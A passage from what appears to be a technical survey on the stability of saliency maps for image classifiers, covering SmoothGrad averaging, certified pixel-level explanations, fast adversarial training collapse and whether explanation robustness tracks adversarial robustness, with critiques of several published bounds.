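C₁ is small if a perturbation's effect on the output varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the size of the map's errors. C₂ is at most 1, and is small if the errors at different points cancel. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, averaging cuts infidelity by at least 37.5%. The theorem as printed allows C₁ up to 0.71, but the bound only works below 0.25, where its denominator reaches zero. Both constants are maxima over all inputs, which nobody can compute for a deep network. The theorem therefore explains why averaging can improve a map, but testers can't use it to predict whether it will.

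Yeh and colleagues averaged 200 maps from an l-infinity ball of radius 0.2. The table shows each score before and after averaging. Infidelity can be compared only within a row, because the perturbations differ between rows. All the maps except the one for handwritten digits include multiplication by the image.

| Map and dataset | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, handwritten digits | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
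| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient, ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

The paper says that averaging improved both measures in every case, but the gradient map for CIFAR-10 did not become more stable. On ImageNet, the maps became about twice as stable, while infidelity hardly changed.

A study with 16 people is more discouraging. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to rely on a photograph and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked people to work out from the map which of the two a network was using. People were right 47% of the time with gradient maps and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing, even though averaging had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. With a map built to minimise infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. Each figure comes from only 32 answers, but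 that is enough to distinguish 88% from chance.

### A constant map is perfectly stable

A method that returns the same map for every image has a max-sensitivity of zero, but its maps are useless as explanations. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure, and it applies to any score that rewards stability alone.

Heavy averaging can make an explanation map more stable but less faithful to the classifier. On handwritten digits, as the smoothing radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 2.0 puts three quarters of the sampled values outside the valid range, so the average mostly describes how the network responds to noise. Testers should therefore choose the radius with the lowest infidelity, not the lowest sensitivity.

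It also helps to check that the map still depends on the network. When Yeh and colleagues randomised the final layer, averaging raised the rank correlation of absolute values from 0.57 to 0.62, so by this measure the map depended slightly less on what that layer had learned. With signed values, the correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.10, which suggests that the map depended more on it.

### The trade-off between stability and fidelity

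Ye and Farnia (2025) report in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that averaging makes maps more stable but less faithful. Yeh and colleagues found that it lowered infidelity, but the two papers measure different things, so their results need not conflict.

Ye and Farnia consider a map stable if two networks trained on different data produce similar maps for the same image. They define fidelity error as the distance between the averaged map and the original. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as σ grew, the two networks' averaged maps became more alike but moved further from the originals.

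In the two-input example, averaging changes the map from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This creates a fidelity error of 0.71 but reduces the error in predicting the effect of b to zero. So a large fidelity error matters only to someone who wants the exact slope at this image. Ye and Farnia suggest prioritizing fidelity when investigating a single misclassification, and stability when using maps to learn about the data in general.

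Averaging made gradient maps modestly more stable. For two ResNet-50s trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs, averaging 100 gradient maps with σ at 15% of the pixel range raised structural similarity from 0.163 to 0.227. The overlap between the 500 most important pixels, measured as intersection over union, rose from 0.061 to 0.122. This is an increase from roughly 57 shared pixels to 109, so nearly four fifths still differed. For Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, structural similarity fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.846.

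None of these figures says how much a map changes when the image moves, since the image stayed the same and the network changed.

### Why neighbouring averages must be similar

Stability to changes in the image can follow from geometry. Let h(x) be the average map over a ball centred on x, and move the centre a short way to x̃. The two balls overlap, and the points they share contribute equally to both averages. Only the points that lie in one ball and not the other can make a difference, so

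‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖ ≤ M · U/V,

where M is the greatest length the original map can have, V is the volume of one ball and U is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two. In one dimension, two intervals of length 2 with centres 0.2 apart have U = 0.4 and V = 2, so the average can change by at most 0.2M. The argument needs no assumption about the network except that its maps have a bounded length, so jumps in a ReLU network's gradient do no harm.

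For photographs, the overlap depends on the length of the move compared with the noise in each value. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the image moves by a Euclidean length s, the shared part is

2(1 − Φ(s/2σ)),

where Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution. This is exact for Gaussian noise and very nearly true of a large l2 ball with the same noise per value. With σ = 0.15:

| Length of the move | Overlap | Largest possible change in the average |
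|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 74% | 0.52M |
| 0.50 | 10% | 1.81M |
| 1.52 (one grey level in every value) | 0.00004% | 2.00M |

Two maps of length at most M can't differ by more than 2M, so the last row guarantees nothing. A typical draw from an l-infinity ball of radius 0.02 is even further away, at 4.48. The experiments on ImageNet suggest that averaged maps can still be stable at such distances, but the overlap argument can't prove it.

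Agarwal and colleagues state a similar result for SmoothGrad, that the average changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of movement. If G is the greatest length of the gradient, this limit is too low. The function |x| has a slope of −1 or 1, so G = 1, but its averaged slope changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ near zero. The correct limit is 0.8G/σ, which agrees with the first row of the table.

### A certificate that doesn't hold

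Wang and Kong use the overlap argument to certify the direction of the averaged map. They claim that its cosine similarity with the averaged map of any image within the radius is at least

T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + (M·U/V)²).

For integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, the reported values of T on ImageNet range from 0.17 to 0.30, with averages taken over 100,000 points. A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the guarantee would be weak even if it were valid.

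As printed, however, the formula is wrong. It assumes that the worst possible change is at right angles to the map, but a change that partly opposes the map turns it further. In the earlier example of |x|, averaging the slope over an interval that extends 1 to either side gives 0.1 when the interval is centred on 0.1, and −0.1 when it is centred on −0.1. The map reverses, so the cosine is −1, well below the formula's lower bound of 0.45.

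The correct lower bound is √(1 − (M·U/V)²/‖h‖²). It applies only if the largest possible change is shorter than the averaged map, which corresponds to a T above 0.71. The highest value in the published tables is 0.64, so none of those values is a guarantee. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 images of handwritten digits for each setting and found no similarity below T. This is useful evidence that the maps were stable, but like any search, it cannot rule out a lower similarity that the attacks missed.

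### A certificate for individual pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a simpler statement about each pixel, namely whether it belongs among the most important K% of the image. Their standard procedure is:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, using Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15.
2. Compute the attribution map of each copy, and label the top K% of its pixels 1 and the rest 0.
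3. Count the labels that each pixel receives across the 100 maps.
4. Certify a pixel's more common label if a statistical test shows that its true probability is above 0.75. Otherwise, abstain and colour the pixel grey.

A certified pixel keeps its majority label for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10,

with 99.9% confidence. This holds because moving the image by a length s can lower a label's probability from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). Starting from 0.75, the probability can't fall to one half until the move reaches 0.10. It can fall below 0.75 much sooner, so the same procedure might abstain on the pixel at a neighbouring image. What stays the same is the majority.

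For a single pixel, the statistical test requires at least 89 matching labels out of 100 to reach 99.9% confidence. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and making the confidence cover all of them at once raises the requirement to 96 under the simplest correction.

The radius is also very small. A move of 0.10 could change a single colour value by 26 grey levels, but changing every value by just one grey level is a move of 1.52, about fifteen times the certified radius. More noise or a higher threshold would enlarge the radius. With 100 draws and σ = 0.15, though, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than about 0.15. To reach 1.52 with a threshold of 0.99, the tester would need about 1,800 unanimous draws and σ = 0.65, which is enough noise to obscure the photograph.

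Anani and colleagues tested twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet networks with 100 photographs. For maps computed at the input of a ResNet-18, they could certify almost no pixels for the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, or integrated gradients, although stability tests often use such gradient maps. RISE certified the most pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and both did much better than the gradient methods. RISE covers the image with random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the resulting class score. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network by fixed rules.

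The constant-map objection applies here in practice. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient maps at the network's final layer, they got nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image. These maps had some of the highest certification rates but located the object no better than chance.

Even a map of random numbers, redrawn for each sample, can score well. If K is 5%, each pixel falls outside the top group in 95% of draws, above the threshold of 75%. With enough draws, the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant and report a perfect rate. A tester should therefore report the number of pixels certified as important separately from the total.

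The certificate covers only the vote over noisy maps. The ordinary gradient map can still be unstable. In the ripple example, the gradient at the point itself goes from 6 to −4 within a single grey level, while the average slope stays close to 1. To benefit from the guarantee, someone has to use the certified map, including its grey areas.

### Guarantees about the prediction instead of the map

Verified perturbation analysis proves limits on the network's output. It propagates the whole ball through the network and computes lower and upper limits for every unit that hold for all inputs in the ball. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both between −0.1 and 0.1, then x₁ − x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, and a ReLU turns that range into 0 to 0.2.

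EVA, one of the methods in *Sparks of Explainability*, uses these limits to build an attribution map. It computes an upper limit on how far any other class could overtake the original class within the ball. It then holds one region of the image fixed, computes the limit again, and scores the region's importance by how much the limit drops.

On the toy loss with a radius of 0.1, we can use exact maxima in place of the limits and treat the loss as the other class's lead. The maximum over the ball is 0.25. It falls to 0.05 if x₁ stays at 0, to 0.248 if x₂ does, and to 0.2 if x₃ does, so the three dimensions score 0.2, 0.002 and 0.05. Local Attribution ranked dimension 2 above dimension 3, but EVA scores it far lower because moving x₂ can hardly raise the loss.

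The analysis covers every point, so it can't miss a rare one as sampling can. But the limits can be much too wide. If two units both have the value x₁, a simple analysis gives their difference a range of −0.2 to 0.2, although it is always zero. This excess width grows from layer to layer, and in a deep network it can obscure the differences between regions. The limits also don't measure how much EVA's own map would change if the image moved.

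*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* takes another approach, called soft stability, which adds no noise to the image. It keeps only the features that an explanation selects, hides the others, and then reveals a few of the hidden ones at random to see whether the prediction stays the same. To estimate the stability rate within e, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error, a tester needs

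N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

independent trials. For e = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is 150 trials for any network and any number of features.

Suppose an explanation selects 10 of the 49 patches in a photograph and has a stability rate of 95%. Those 10 patches support the prediction well, even when a few more are revealed. After an imperceptible change to the photograph, the same method could select 10 completely different patches, also with a rate of 95%. Both explanations would pass the stability test, but a test that compares the two maps would show no overlap.

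## What the result says about adversarial robustness

A stability test measures how much an explanation changes, while adversarial robustness concerns whether the predicted class changes. Neither result can be inferred from the other, even though both tests explore the same ball around the image and often use the same gradients. They depend on different properties of the network, so a network can do well on either test while failing the other.

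### Gradient size and gradient change

Let m(x) be the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its closest rival, and let g be the gradient of m at the image. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ,

∇m(x + δ) ≈ g + Hδ,

where H is the Hessian of the margin. The class changes when g·δ is negative enough to use up the margin, so robustness depends on the size of g. The map changes by Hδ, which doesn't involve g at all.

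Moving every value by ε against the sign of its gradient lowers the margin by ε Σ|g_i|. To first order, the class therefore changes once ε reaches

m(x) / Σ|g_i|.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of estimate for Euclidean distances, dividing by the length of g. Doubling all the class scores doubles both the margin and the gradient, so a large gradient is a problem only if the margin is small by comparison.

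Two artificial classifiers of a photograph with 150,528 values show how far apart the two properties can be. Both have a margin of about 10, and neither has a slope steeper than 0.01. The first is linear, and all its slopes have size 0.01. The margin of the second is

m(x) = 10 + 0.00001 Σ sin(1000x_i),

which gives it slopes of 0.01 cos(1000x_i).

| | Linear classifier | Rippled classifier |
|---|---|---|
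| Effect on the map of adding 0.00314 to every value | None | Every entry reverses |
| Smallest l-infinity change that alters the class | 0.0066 (1.7 grey levels) | None exists |

The linear classifier has a perfectly stable map but fragile predictions. The rippled classifier's map reverses within a single grey level, yet its margin always stays between 8.5 and 11.5, so no change to the image can alter the class. The first-order formula predicts a class change at around 0.01 for the rippled classifier because it assumes the slopes stay constant. A stability test can show when that assumption is wrong.

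Curvature provides a partial link between the two properties. Huang and colleagues prove that within a Euclidean distance r of the image,

|L(x′) − L(x)| ≤ ‖∇L(x)‖·r + K·r²/2,

where K limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change per unit of distance. The same K limits the change in the gradient map to K·r. Training that lowers K therefore tightens the limits on both the loss and the map, while training that only shrinks the gradient at the image tightens the limit on the loss alone. These are only upper limits, and a ReLU network whose gradient jumps inside the ball has no finite K.

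### Gradient alignment

One stability score has a direct connection to attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, define gradient alignment as

the average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η is a uniform draw from the l-infinity ball and the average runs over images and draws. It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball, and is close to 0 if the gradients at the image and at a random neighbour are nearly at right angles.

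Gradient alignment is related to the share of sign flips. If every gradient entry has the same size at both points and a share f of the signs flips, then

cosine = 1 − 2f.

Flipping a quarter of the signs gives a cosine of 0.5, and flipping half gives 0, about what we would expect from two unrelated gradients.

When gradient entries differ in size, the fraction of flipped signs can show a large change while the cosine shows a small one, or the reverse. On the toy loss, moving x₂ from 0 to 0.04 changes the gradient from (2, 0.2, −0.5) to (2, −0.2, −0.5). This flips a third of the signs, but the cosine is still 0.98 because the flipped entry is small. A gradient change from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1) flips no signs but lowers the cosine to 0.20. Both measures are computed from the same gradients, so a tester may as well report both.

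If the gradient is constant across the ball, FGSM finds the worst point exactly. High alignment therefore suggests that a single step is a good attack, but not that the attack will fail. For example, the linear classifier has an alignment of exactly 1, and FGSM easily changes its predicted class.

### Why one-step adversarial training can collapse

Adversarial training trains a classifier on the worst perturbed inputs an attack can find around each training image. PGD is the usual attack, but taking ten steps for every image requires a lot of computation. One-step training with FGSM takes much less computation but can fail suddenly.

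Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded such a failure in a ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment also dropped sharply.

A loss with one input shows how this can happen. Let the loss be 40δ − 400δ² when the input moves by δ, with a limit of 0.1 in either direction. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves the input by the full 0.1, where the loss is 0 again. The maximum is 1, at δ = 0.05. Training only on the FGSM point would not penalize this peak. The slope is negative beyond the peak, which is a quarter of the allowed range, so the gradient alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

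Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD, the repeated attack, was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, the one-step attack. FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD while the gradients still agreed, but it became useless once they no longer agreed.

A popular remedy is to start FGSM from a random point in the ball. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, this raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the accuracy under PGD was again 0%. They argue that randomness helps only because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, so the gradient at the start is still a good approximation at the end. For ε = 8/255, reducing the FGSM step to 7/255 with no random start gave 45.35% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while plain FGSM reached 36.35%. All three figures come from networks whose training stopped before the collapse.

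They also tested whether training only on corners of the ball was the cause. They modified ten-step PGD so that it always ended at a corner, and the resulting network was 50.64% accurate, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD. The important step seems to be rechecking the gradient on the way to the corner. Gradient-sign sampling also does this, so having its points at corners does not in itself make it worse at finding high losses.

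To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a term to the training objective that rewards gradient alignment. They report that this lets one-step training work at larger radii. Its success supports their explanation, but other remedies also work. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients gives better results in half the training time. They also found they could drop the alignment term and just add noise to the training images. Low alignment is a sign that a one-step attack may be misleading, but we can train a robust network without controlling alignment directly.

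### Clearer maps are not always steadier

Researchers noticed early on that robust networks tend to have clearer gradient maps. An ordinary network's map often looks like noise, while a robust network's map shows recognisable parts of the photograph. Etmann and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier of two classes that picks the class from the sign of x·z, where z holds the weights. The distance from x to the nearest image of the other class is

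|x·z| / ‖z‖.

For images of a given length, this distance is greatest when z points in the same direction as x, that is, when the gradient map looks like the image. For example, the image (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 from the boundary if the weights are (1, 0), and 1 from the boundary if they are (0.6, 0.8).

For a neural network, they compute the same quantity with the gradient of the predicted class's score in place of z, and call it alignment. This alignment compares the map with the image, whereas gradient alignment compares two gradients.

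To test the idea, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and trained 16 smaller networks on handwritten digits. They varied the networks' robustness by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient with different strengths, rather than by using adversarial training. They then attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the median similarity between image and map rose with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example. On the digits, it rose at first and then levelled off.

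This result is good evidence that robust networks have maps that look more like the image, but not that the maps are more stable, because the experiment compares each map with its own image and not with the maps of nearby images. In the linear example, both classifiers have perfectly stable maps, although only one of the maps looks like the image.

Networks can also be trained directly for stable explanations. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a training method that penalises differences between the gradient map of an image and that of an attacked copy. On handwritten digits, a stronger penalty made the maps considerably more stable and hardly changed classification accuracy. That accuracy doesn't show whether the network also became harder to attack.

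### Steadier under noise, less steady relative to the output

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured how adversarial training affects stability itself. They expected it to help because of a bound for a network with one layer, f(x) = h(w·x), where h is a smooth function. The change in its gradient map is at most

(largest |h″|) · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

The gradient has length |h′|·‖w‖. In this model, smaller weights tend to reduce both the size of the gradient and how much it can change, which is one reason adversarial robustness and explanation stability might improve together in practice. Real networks have many layers, though, and the bound doesn't cover ReLUs because their slope jumps.

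They trained networks with and without adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They then computed maps for 1,000 test images that all the compared networks classified correctly. In one stability test, they added Gaussian noise that left the class unchanged and measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps. Adversarial training improved this score on all three datasets.

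The other test was relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's raw outputs. A lower score means a more stable map, and adversarial training raised the score.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack | Relative output stability, gradient map | Relative output stability, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.5% → 67.7% | 11.03 → 13.12 | 7.26 → 9.19 |
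| CIFAR-10 | 4.8% → 54.3% | 2.33 → 2.55 | 4.25 → 4.48 |
| Imagenette | 1.6% → 12.2% | 2.74 → 2.88 | 5.56 → 5.60 |

All six stability scores got worse, though some only slightly, and the paper gives no measure of their spread. The Imagenette network is also a weak test, since its 12.2% accuracy under attack is close to what guessing among ten classes would give.

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training, explanations can change even when the outputs barely do. But the score divides the change in the map by the change in the outputs. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its outputs steady, so a smaller denominator alone could produce a higher score. Suppose a small change to the image alters the map by 40% and the outputs by 2.0 before training, for a score of 0.2. If the same change alters the map by only 20% and the outputs by 0.5 after training, the score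 rises to 0.4, even though the map has become twice as stable.

Sparser maps could also explain part of the pattern. Adversarial training concentrated importance in fewer pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the Gini index of the gradient map from 0.54 to 0.74, where 0 means all pixels are equally important and a value close to 1 means a single pixel has nearly all the importance. Even if the maps were no more or less stable than before, this greater sparsity could improve their SSIM, which is higher for sparse maps, and worsen their relative output stability, which divides by their near-zero entries.

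Sparsity probably isn't the whole explanation. A third set of networks combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the features in an early layer. Their gradient maps were almost as sparse, with a Gini index of 0.73 on Fashion-MNIST, but relative output stability improved from 13.12 to 11.77. Blurring also improved the results of the noise test. It is less clear whether blurring made the maps more stable than those of ordinary networks. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network scored 4.25, while the network with blurring scored 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another.

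Reporting changes in the map and the outputs separately would show which of the two changed. Until then, this study is better evidence that the two stability scores can disagree than that adversarial training makes explanations unstable.

In a study, 65 graduate students preferred the maps of robust networks. Their average trust rating was 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring added. The students judged how the maps looked, so these ratings don't measure how stable the maps were.

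### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

Huang and colleagues report a "strong correlation" between robust classification and robust explanations. They compared five ways of training a network on each of three datasets. One method penalises the size of the input gradient, another penalises the size of the Hessian, and a third penalises both. They used their genetic search to find the worst points near each of 100 images per dataset.

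The first number in each table cell is the largest lead a rival class gained over the original class, so a negative value means the original class stayed ahead. The second is the lowest correlation between the original map and the map of an altered image that kept its class.

| Training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4; 0.06 | 42.6; 0.02 | 51.1; 0.08 |
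| Gradient penalty | 11.4; 0.10 | 42.3; 0.01 | 25.3; 0.06 |
| Hessian penalty | 10.6; 0.17 | 9.0; 0.08 | 18.7; 0.09 |
| Both penalties | 10.0; 0.20 | 8.5; 0.06 | 25.4; 0.06 |
| Adversarial training | −0.2; 0.21 | −0.7; 0.25 | −0.5; 0.55 |

Adversarial training gave the best result on both measures in all three datasets. On the digits, it also reduced the estimated share of the ball where the map changes, from about 2% to less than one part in a trillion. Accuracy fell on the harder datasets, for example from 87.8% to 70.3% on CIFAR-10.

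Huang and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. Ranking the five networks by each measure gives a Spearman correlation of 1.0 for the digits, 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.67 for the faces. With five networks, a value of 0.8 or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The correlation is positive on every dataset, but five networks are too few to call it "strong".

The faces also show that a classifier's prediction can become more robust without its explanation becoming more stable. Penalising the gradient halved the rival class's lead, from 51.1 to 25.3, but the worst correlation between maps went from 0.08 to 0.06. The first-order expansion allows for this, since a smaller gradient makes the predicted class harder to change but doesn't necessarily make the gradient vary less between nearby images.

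Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, argue that classification robustness and explanation robustness are not inherently linked. Their attack tries to turn the explanation map of one image into that of another. They measure explanation robustness by the squared distance left between the two maps when the attack ends, with a larger distance indicating a more robust explanation. On CIFAR-10, they used 150 images, which give 22,350 pairs.

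The first experiments used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting that controls how much weight robustness gets. As this weight rose from 0 to 10, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 34.87%. The distance before the attack rose from 10.4 to 18.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), and the distance remaining after it rose from 6.2 to 11.6. Remaining distance and accuracy under attack rose together, but the share of the distance that the attack removed barely changed, from about 40% at weight 0 to 38% at weight 10.

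Next, they added a term to adversarial training that changes how the map responds to random noise:

λ‖Φ(x + ζ) − Φ(x)‖²,

where Φ is the attribution map and ζ is the noise. A positive λ penalises changes in the map, and a negative λ rewards them. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Added term | Accuracy under attack | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share remaining |
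|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% |
| Penalises changes in the map | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Rewards changes in the map | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% |

The last two networks differ by a factor of six in final distance but hardly at all in accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanation robustness can vary independently of adversarial robustness.

However, most of that difference was there before the attack began. In all ten combinations of dataset and network tested this way, the network rewarded for changing its map ended with the larger distance. If we divide each final distance by the starting one, that network does better in five cases and worse in the other five.

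The distance also depends on how concentrated the maps are. Suppose each map spreads a total importance of 1 evenly over k pixels, and the two maps share no pixels. The squared distance between them is then 2/k, so using a tenth as many pixels makes it ten times as large. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the networks rewarded for changing their maps highlighted the fewest pixels.

A network that gives every image the same map would get the worst possible score on this measure, a distance of zero, but a perfect max-sensitivity. The two papers' conclusions therefore conflict partly because the papers define a robust explanation differently. Huang and colleagues measure how far an attacker can move the map from the original, while Chen and colleagues measure how close an attacker can bring it to a chosen target.

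The two papers also change the networks in different ways. Huang and colleagues compare penalties and adversarial training, which can affect the class and the map together. Chen and colleagues keep adversarial training and add a term that acts only on the map. Two properties can improve together under the usual training methods even if training for only one of them may not improve the other.

It is therefore plausible that the two properties can be separated, and the rippled classifier shows that this is possible in principle. The experiments support this conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests. Its introduction says that penalising changes in the map makes explanations less robust, but its conclusion says that the method makes them more robust. On Fashion-MNIST, one network's accuracy rises from 62.85% on intact images to 73.98% under attack, which points to a problem in the evaluation,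 because a good attack should never raise accuracy.

A fairer comparison would use networks with the same accuracy under attack. It would measure both how far an attack can move each map from the original and how close the attack can bring the map to a target. It should use normalised maps and report how concentrated they are.

### What a stability score implies about adversarial examples

A stability score can rule out adversarial examples only in combination with the margin and the size of the gradient. Let M be the largest change in the margin's gradient anywhere in the l-infinity ball, measured as a sum of absolute changes. Along the straight line from the image to any point x′ in the ball, the average gradient differs from g by at most M, so

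m(x′) ≥ m(x) − ε(Σ|g_i| + M).

If the right-hand side is positive for every rival class, the ball contains no adversarial examples. Suppose the margin is 6, Σ|g_i| is 400 and ε is 0.01. The original gradient term can reduce the margin by at most 4, which leaves 2. The class can't change unless M is at least 200, which is half the total size of the original map.

This argument also holds for ReLU networks, but it needs the true maximum, M. Sampling and searching give only a lower bound on M, so putting a sampled max-sensitivity into the formula produces an estimate without a guarantee.

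The formula also lets a tester infer instability from an adversarial example, without computing a second gradient map. If PGD finds such an example in that same ball, M must be at least 200, so the margin's gradient map is unstable somewhere between the image and the adversarial example.

Many stability scores can't go into this formula. Cosine similarity, rank correlation and SSIM depend little or not at all on the size of the gradient, so a robust network and a fragile one can get the same score.

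The choice of map matters too. Adding the same rippled function to every class score makes each score's map fluctuate but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the predicted class unchanged. Etmann and colleagues make the related point that the decision depends on differences between scores, not on the scores themselves. A tester interested in robustness should therefore use the gradient of the margin or the loss.

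A change in the explanation map isn't a reliable sign of an adversarial example. Harmless random noise can also change the map, and some adversarial examples leave it almost unchanged.

Gradient alignment helps with choosing an attack. If it is close to 1 and the ball is small, FGSM probably gives a good estimate of the network's accuracy under stronger attacks. If it is low, a good FGSM result is very weak evidence of robustness, as with the network that scored 86.7% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, so the tester needs to run PGD. Running 50 steps from each of ten random starts takes about 500 gradients per image, half as many as a stability test with 1,000 draws.
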